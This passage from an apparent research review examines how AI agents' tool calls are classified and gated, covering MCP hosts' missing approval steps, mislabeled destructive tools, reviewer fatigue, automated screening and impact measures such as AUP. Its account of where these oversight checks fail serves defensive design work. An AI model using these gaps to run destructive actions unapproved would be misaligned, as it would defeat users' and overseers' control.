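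### Most hosts ignore the labels

A better approval prompt can't help if the host application never shows it. *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, recommends but doesn't require that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms*, published in November 2026, traced what 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits do by default when an agent calls an ordinary MCP tool.

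| Default behaviour | Hosts |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 |
| Ask the user | 7 |
| Decide from the tool's annotations | 1 (Codex CLI) |
| Let a language model decide | 1 (Qwen Code) |

By default, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts. Seven of those asked the user for approval with or without the label, and the other 32 didn't ask. The 32 are 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 developer kits, most of which offer some way to add an approval step. Users can change these defaults, and some closed-source applications are stricter.

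A broader survey had similar results. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub. Of these, 37.2% had an approval step, 77.2% had lists that turn servers or tools on or off in advance, and a fifth had neither.

The server that provides a tool can also request confirmation by sending the user a question through the host. *When Neither Side Confirms* estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side. The researchers found 168 tools that request confirmation by default, but 130 of these can still run when the host can't pass the question on. Thirty run without confirmation, and the other 100 accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself. The developers of one server for mapping software turned its confirmation off by default because they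 expected hosts to request it, but many hosts also leave confirmation to someone else.

### More approvals, more prompts

The same study calculated what would happen if these defaults changed. The researchers paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and checked whether a person would have to approve the call. They did the same for tools that an automated search had wrongly flagged as destructive.

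| Default | Destructive: runs without approval | Destructive: server refuses | Not destructive: user gets a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless a person has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

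Following the labels would close most of the gap without making the tools unusable. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their developers marked as read-only or non-destructive. The true figure is probably higher, because the automated search missed many destructive tools. Including these tools raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The drawback is that users would get prompts for 82.6% of the harmless pairs instead of 32.5%. These were tools that already looked suspicious, so the increase might be smaller for an ordinary search tool. Much of the increase also comes from labels that are missing or too severe, but better labels might not help much with agents that often change things. In the replay described earlier, Waghmare and Sufi's classes produced nine more pauses in harmless runs than a rule that paused every write.

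Reviewers can approve harmful calls by mistake. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about everything can be less safe than asking less often, because a tired reviewer approves the harmful call along with the routine ones. In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, the testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. If users did that badly with MCP tools, most harmful calls would still go through even if every host asked about them.

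Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, the gap suggests that hosts should use consequence labels to choose which calls software examines closely, and ask a person only about the few that the software can't settle. In the simulated day, the group with a model screening actions saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked only slightly less than the group that decided everything.

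Automated checks have drawbacks too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 research papers and open-source systems, objects that commercial agents tend to offer them as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control them. All 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* said they would sooner trust a tool that followed their own rules and asked them than a model that decided by itself. But people's sense of control may be a poor guide to how well a system protects them. In Yan's experiment, participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, including the group that let the most unrequested actions through.

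## Is a domain-independent taxonomy possible in principle?

One list of questions about consequences could probably serve every environment, but the answers would differ because they depend on facts about each setting and on what people there care about. People designing classification schemes for websites, banks and coding tools have settled on many of the same questions, such as whether anyone can undo an action. None of the four main arguments against a universal taxonomy rules out shared questions.

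### What separately designed schemes share

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a taxonomy meant to be universal. Its seven classes are reading, adding data, modifying data, destroying data, small payments, large payments, and commitments to outsiders. The table compares its published definitions with those of four schemes described earlier.

| Question | Schemes that cover it | Schemes that don't |
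|---|---|---|
| Does the action change anything? | All five | – |
| Does it reach other people or outside systems? | All five | – |
| Can someone undo it? | WebGuard, Reversibility Classes, financial classes, Chen | MCP hints, though "destructive" comes close |
| Does it move money? | WebGuard, financial classes, Chen | MCP hints, Reversibility Classes |
| Does it change anyone's access or powers? | Reversibility Classes, financial classes | MCP hints, WebGuard, Chen |
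| Does it reveal private information? | Reversibility Classes (anything sent to outsiders), financial classes (through a separate modifier) | MCP hints, WebGuard, Chen |

Two more schemes sort actions by how hard they are to undo. *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that write their own tools, has a class for effects where the software can restore the agent's own state but outsiders may already have seen the result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) classifies actions as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible.

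This overlap is some evidence that the questions are useful outside the settings where people first asked them. Several designers drew on the same earlier research, though, which weakens this evidence. The schemes also overlap least on the questions about access and private information, which matter most when an agent finds a password.

### Losses that matter to almost anyone

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives a reason to expect some common ground. In *Reframing Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) separates "value impact", which matters only to those with particular values, from "objective impact", which matters to nearly everyone affected, whatever their goals.

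Turner imagines robots that care only about collecting pebbles. If every pebble on their planet turned into some other rock, the robots would lose everything they valued, but a human visitor would only find it odd. An asteroid hitting Earth, however, would be a disaster for anyone living there, including a visiting robot, which couldn't collect pebbles if it were destroyed. An event can be "objective" without mattering everywhere, since the robots at home wouldn't mind the asteroid.

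A hospital, a games company and a charity have different goals, but all three would be set back if an agent emptied their bank accounts, locked them out of their computers or destroyed the only copy of their records. Money, access and working systems are useful for almost any purpose. This is a good reason to check in every environment how an agent's actions affect them, even though the size of the loss varies.

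Turner's distinction is less helpful for harms that depend on personal values. Publishing a patient's diagnosis might leave the patient's money and abilities untouched, but the patient might still mind it more than losing a month's pay. A scale that counted only losses that hinder nearly all goals would rate the leak too low. The distinction therefore supports a shared core of questions, but people would have to add others.

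### Does impact depend on how someone describes the world?

Anyone measuring a change must first decide what can change. In the earlier vase example, the penalty for the same breakage was 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how finely the model described the pieces. If the measurement depends on the description, a universal scale would need a universal description of the world, and nobody has one.

The same problem affects practical tests of whether an undo is "exact". For Git, Waghmare and Sufi compared the latest commit, changes waiting to be committed, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. They left out Git's log of earlier positions and any commits that no longer belonged to a branch. For SQLite, they compared the tables and rows but not how the database arranges them on disk.

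These limits suit a programmer who wants their work back, but they would be wrong for a security team. Suppose an agent commits a file containing a password, undoes the commit and deletes the file. By Waghmare and Sufi's measure, the repository could look exactly as it did before the file existed, but the password would still be in the abandoned commit, where anyone with access to the computer could find it.

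Turner replies that impact depends mainly on what people can do, rather than on the state of the world. A $20,000 bonus matters to someone because of what they can now do, and learning that matter consists of particles doesn't change how they feel about it. AUP accordingly scores changes in what the agent could achieve, so describing a broken vase in more detail need not change the penalty. But a designer still has to choose the goals used in the calculation, so the measure depends less on how someone describes objects and more on that choice.

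A simpler reply, for a taxonomy, is to state the description openly. Because Waghmare and Sufi list what they compared, a security team can see what is missing and add it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command. Reverting a local file, for example, doesn't retract a release, and cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied. A general scheme could require every organisation to define "restored" without requiring them all to use the same definition.

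### Can a measure be value-free, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder objection in online discussions of AUP with Turner in 2018. Shah doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful things. Shah presented this as a belief, not a proof.

Meeting two of the three requirements is easy. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point from its task and nothing for staying idle, and a rule deducts 2 points for any action. Acting then earns at most −1, so the agent does nothing. The rule doesn't refer to human values, and it prevents the agent from causing a catastrophe through its actions, but it also makes the agent useless.

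Shah used AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, to show why values are hard to leave out. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at games, the program's success would have been catastrophic, even though its moves would have been the same. A measure that ignores values must give the real and hypothetical cases the same score, so it either forbids a harmless achievement or permits what those people would consider a disaster.

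Turner replied that people's actual values aren't like this. Real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, so a measure could detect them without knowing which goals people have. A program can win at Go and still leave people able to switch it off and carry on as before. Turner thought a measure had worked if people could recover from whatever the agent did, and warned against assuming a problem is impossible because nobody has solved it yet.

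Turner also argued that an AUP agent would tend to avoid actions that made people more likely to switch it off, which would make it indirectly sensitive to their approval. Shah answered that if the measure relied heavily on this effect, it would no longer be value-free. That seems right, and it is a tension in Turner's defence, because the more an agent responds to approval, the more its behaviour depends on what the people around it value.

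Recovery is also too weak a standard for everyday use. As in the hospital example, recovering a record can't undo harm that has already happened. Turner was concerned with much larger disasters, for which recovery is a more reasonable test.

The best defense of a taxonomy is to give up the first requirement and let a class depend on human values, as long as it needs less guidance than judging every action from scratch. A clinic could decide once that patient records matter more than marketing copy, and its host could apply that decision to thousands of calls. The class doesn't have to prevent catastrophes by itself either, because doubtful calls can go to a person. Shah's argument doesn't count against such a scheme, but the scheme still depends on people setting its priorities and answering its prompts well.

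### A sale, a vote or a joke

Some consequences exist only because people have rules that create them. The philosopher John Searle called these institutional facts and summarised the rules as "X counts as Y in context C". Raising a hand, for example, counts as a bid at an auction and as a vote at a meeting. An agent that posts a thumbs-up in a work chat might be acknowledging a message, approving a software release or accepting an offer, even though the tool, its argument and the change to the database are the same in each case.

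Even in a single context, one act has many true descriptions. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe gives four descriptions of what one man is doing: moving his arm, working a pump, filling a house's water tank and, because someone has contaminated the water, poisoning the people inside. Donald Davidson (1963) gives the example of a person who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. A scheme that classified actions only by descriptions such as "flipping a switch" or "sending a message" would miss consequences such as alerting the prowler or forming a contract.

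However, a taxonomy can consider several descriptions of an action and use the most serious, instead of picking one as correct. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, the highest applicable effect determines the class. Chen puts commitments to outsiders ahead of everything else, because a company can set money aside against a financial loss but can't cancel another party's obligation by itself. A wire transfer that also binds a vendor therefore counts as a commitment, not as a large payment.

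The question "Does this commit anyone to anything?" also means much the same at an auction as at a meeting, though the answers differ. Someone who knows the institution can often answer it, and software can sometimes look up the answer, for example by checking whether an employee has authority to sign contracts. Chen's system takes its answers from each tool's specification rather than from the agent's account of its actions.

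But a fixed question can still be hard to apply. Chen lists booking a flight as a large payment and booking a reservation as a commitment to an outsider. A booking usually involves both, so Chen's rule should make it a commitment. Davidson's prowler is a harder problem, because the person who flips the light switch doesn't know that doing so also alerts a prowler. Classifiers designed for a single domain have the same weakness, so it is a limit on prediction and not a special objection to a universal taxonomy.

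### What undecidability rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A similar result applies to effects such as deleting files. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. Someone could take a program that never deletes files and add an instruction to delete one when it finishes. The checker's answer would then reveal whether the original program ever finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

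Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled access rights in a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and the rights in the cells. Commands can add or remove rights and create new rows and columns. They asked whether any sequence of commands could give someone a right they weren't supposed to get. They showed that such a table can imitate a general-purpose computer, so the question is as hard as predicting whether a program will finish. The result matters for agents that can create accounts or pass credentials to other agents.

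These results rule out a perfect automatic classifier for arbitrary code and arbitrary access rules, but they don't rule out universal categories. "Deletes a file" is a clear category even if nobody can always predict which programs belong in it. A bank that let its agents run any code would face the same limit even with a taxonomy designed only for its own use.

Classifiers can avoid the problem by being cautious. Waghmare and Sufi give a database command a milder class only when it matches a narrow, recognised form. Starting a query with SELECT, the keyword for retrieving data, isn't enough, because the query may call a function that changes something. Their software applied its rules correctly in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't test whether the rules are right. This approach also classes many harmless commands too severely, because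 it treats any command it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

Another solution is to restrict what programs can do. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found that their question can be answered by a general method if each command makes only one elementary change. In *L3M*, each tool has a fixed list of permitted effects, and the software calculates the tool's class from whichever effect is hardest to undo. A developer can declare a tool less reversible than calculated, but not more. If any tool breaks this rule, the system does not start.

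This calculation is much more reliable than an MCP hint, which a developer can get wrong. But it covers only the kind of effect, not how important the effect is. *L3M* classifies changes to files in the agent's own folders as reversible, whether the file is a lunch menu or a medical record.

A host can also wait until a program tries to do something. It may be unable to predict whether a long script will delete a file, but the operating system can block the deletion when the script attempts it. However, the script's earlier steps will already have happened.

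### Five actions under four schemes

The next table applies four schemes to the same actions. Labels without an asterisk come directly from published examples or rules. Labels with an asterisk apply the published definitions to actions the schemes' designers did not label.

| Action | MCP hints | WebGuard | Reversibility Classes | Financial classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read bank records | Read-only* | SAFE* | R0, no effect* | A1, read |
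| Email an outsider | Open-world, arguably not destructive* | HIGH | R4, irreversible | A7, external communication |
| Delete a file | Destructive* | LOW if recoverable and minor, otherwise HIGH* | R1 with a complete private copy, R4 if unrecoverable* | No clear class; A5, internal writes, is closest* |
| Run a shell command | Destructive and open-world, for a general shell* | Outside its scope* | R4 unless a rule recognises the command* | From A2 (running a calculation) to A11 (deploying to production)* |
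| Pay $25 | Open-world, arguably not destructive* | HIGH* | R2 if refundable at a known cost, R4 if final* | A9, moving funds |

Only five of the twenty labels come directly from the sources, and another careful reader might assign some of the others differently. For example, Zheng and colleagues define HIGH partly by "significant" consequences, and a $25 purchase may not seem significant to everyone.

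All four schemes put reading bank records in their mildest class, although leaked records can do serious harm. Waghmare and Sufi leave that risk to their session tracking, which makes an exception for approved destinations, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* leaves it to the modifier for sensitive data. Several schemes may agree on a mild label only because they all leave out the same fact.

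The schemes also rank actions differently. The Reversibility Classes rank an email to an outsider above a refundable payment, while the financial classes label the payment "irreversible" and the email only "hard to reverse". WebGuard and MCP's hints label both actions the same way. No simple conversion table could translate one scheme's ranks into another's, because the ranks combine different questions.

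None of the four uses the payment amount. A9 covers both a $25 payment and a $25 million one. Chen's taxonomy separates them with a cap, but a small payment isn't always minor. If a bank's agent sends $25 to someone under sanctions, the legal consequences may be serious even if the money comes back the next day.

MCP's label for the shell command has to cover everything the tool could do. The financial classes can describe a particular command, but then running shell commands in general has no single class.

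### Fixed questions, local answers

A middle position is to ask the same questions everywhere and let each organisation answer them. NIST took a similar view when it left the assessment of risk to people who know the deployment.

Chen's paper comes closest to directly testing whether a domain-independent taxonomy is possible. It classifies an action by whether it moves money and how much, whether it binds a third party, whether it adds to stored data or changes what is there, and whether the same system can reverse the change. Each organisation sets a public cap that separates small payments from large ones. The cap stays fixed during an experiment, so an agent's large refunds can't be reclassified as small because it has plenty of budget left.

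The class then determines what happens if the system won't release an action:

| Class | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Reading, adding data, small payment | None; the action goes ahead |
| Modifying data | Record the proposed change without making it |
| Destroying data | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Prepare a draft for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outsider | Pass the request to a person |

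Chen applied the taxonomy to a database, a refund service, and recorded customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Every class had examples in at least one setting, although the database had no payments or outside commitments. The system reserves part of a budget against the possible loss from each risky action, and stops releasing actions when the budget is too small. The budget needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 across the settings, a factor of 22.

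The same classes could therefore describe all four settings, but the stakes were very different. This fits the middle position well, but the evidence is limited because the reserves depend on how the system estimates losses and don't show whether two people would answer the questions the same way. Chen also left tests of other payment caps to future work.

The taxonomy has a more basic gap, which is that Chen's questions don't cover changes to access. Adding data counts as harmless enough to go ahead, so an agent may add a row to a table of customer notes. The same rule lets it add a row to a table of administrators, which may give a stranger control of the whole system. A local cap on payments can't make up for a missing question, so a universal list of questions would have to remain open to new ones.

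Local answers also need checking. An organisation using the Reversibility Classes can treat a private file edit as restorable if it specifies what it will save, how it will restore the file and how long it will keep the copy. Before the edit, the software requires confirmation that the copy exists. Without that confirmation, it uses the original class. A copy of one file can't justify a milder class for a payment, a change to other files or a leak. But the classifier doesn't verify that the copy is complete or that no outsider has seen the change, so a careless organisation could still classify an edit too mildly.

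The financial scheme similarly fixes its twelve action classes but has each institution describe its agent's setting in a standard form. The draft's first proposed milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words, and the planned test is to have different people classify shared examples. The draft lists whether reviewers classify consistently as an open research question. Until someone runs that test, the shared vocabulary is a reasonable proposal with little evidence that people would apply it the same way.

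Software must also be able to use the local answers. MCP already lets a developer attach custom fields to a tool alongside the four shared hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends custom fields for information that matters only where one organisation runs both the server and the host, and for trying out a new label before proposing it for everyone. But an ordinary host won't act on a field it doesn't recognise. If a hospital labelled its tools "delays patient care", the label would have no effect until somebody programmed the hospital's host to pause for it.

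Using the same questions in every setting doesn't guarantee that a model will answer them correctly in a new one. WebGuard used the same three definitions throughout, and its trained model still missed far more of the serious actions on unfamiliar kinds of website than on familiar ones. Asking a model whether an action has "significant" consequences is of limited use if the model has never learned what people on that website consider significant.
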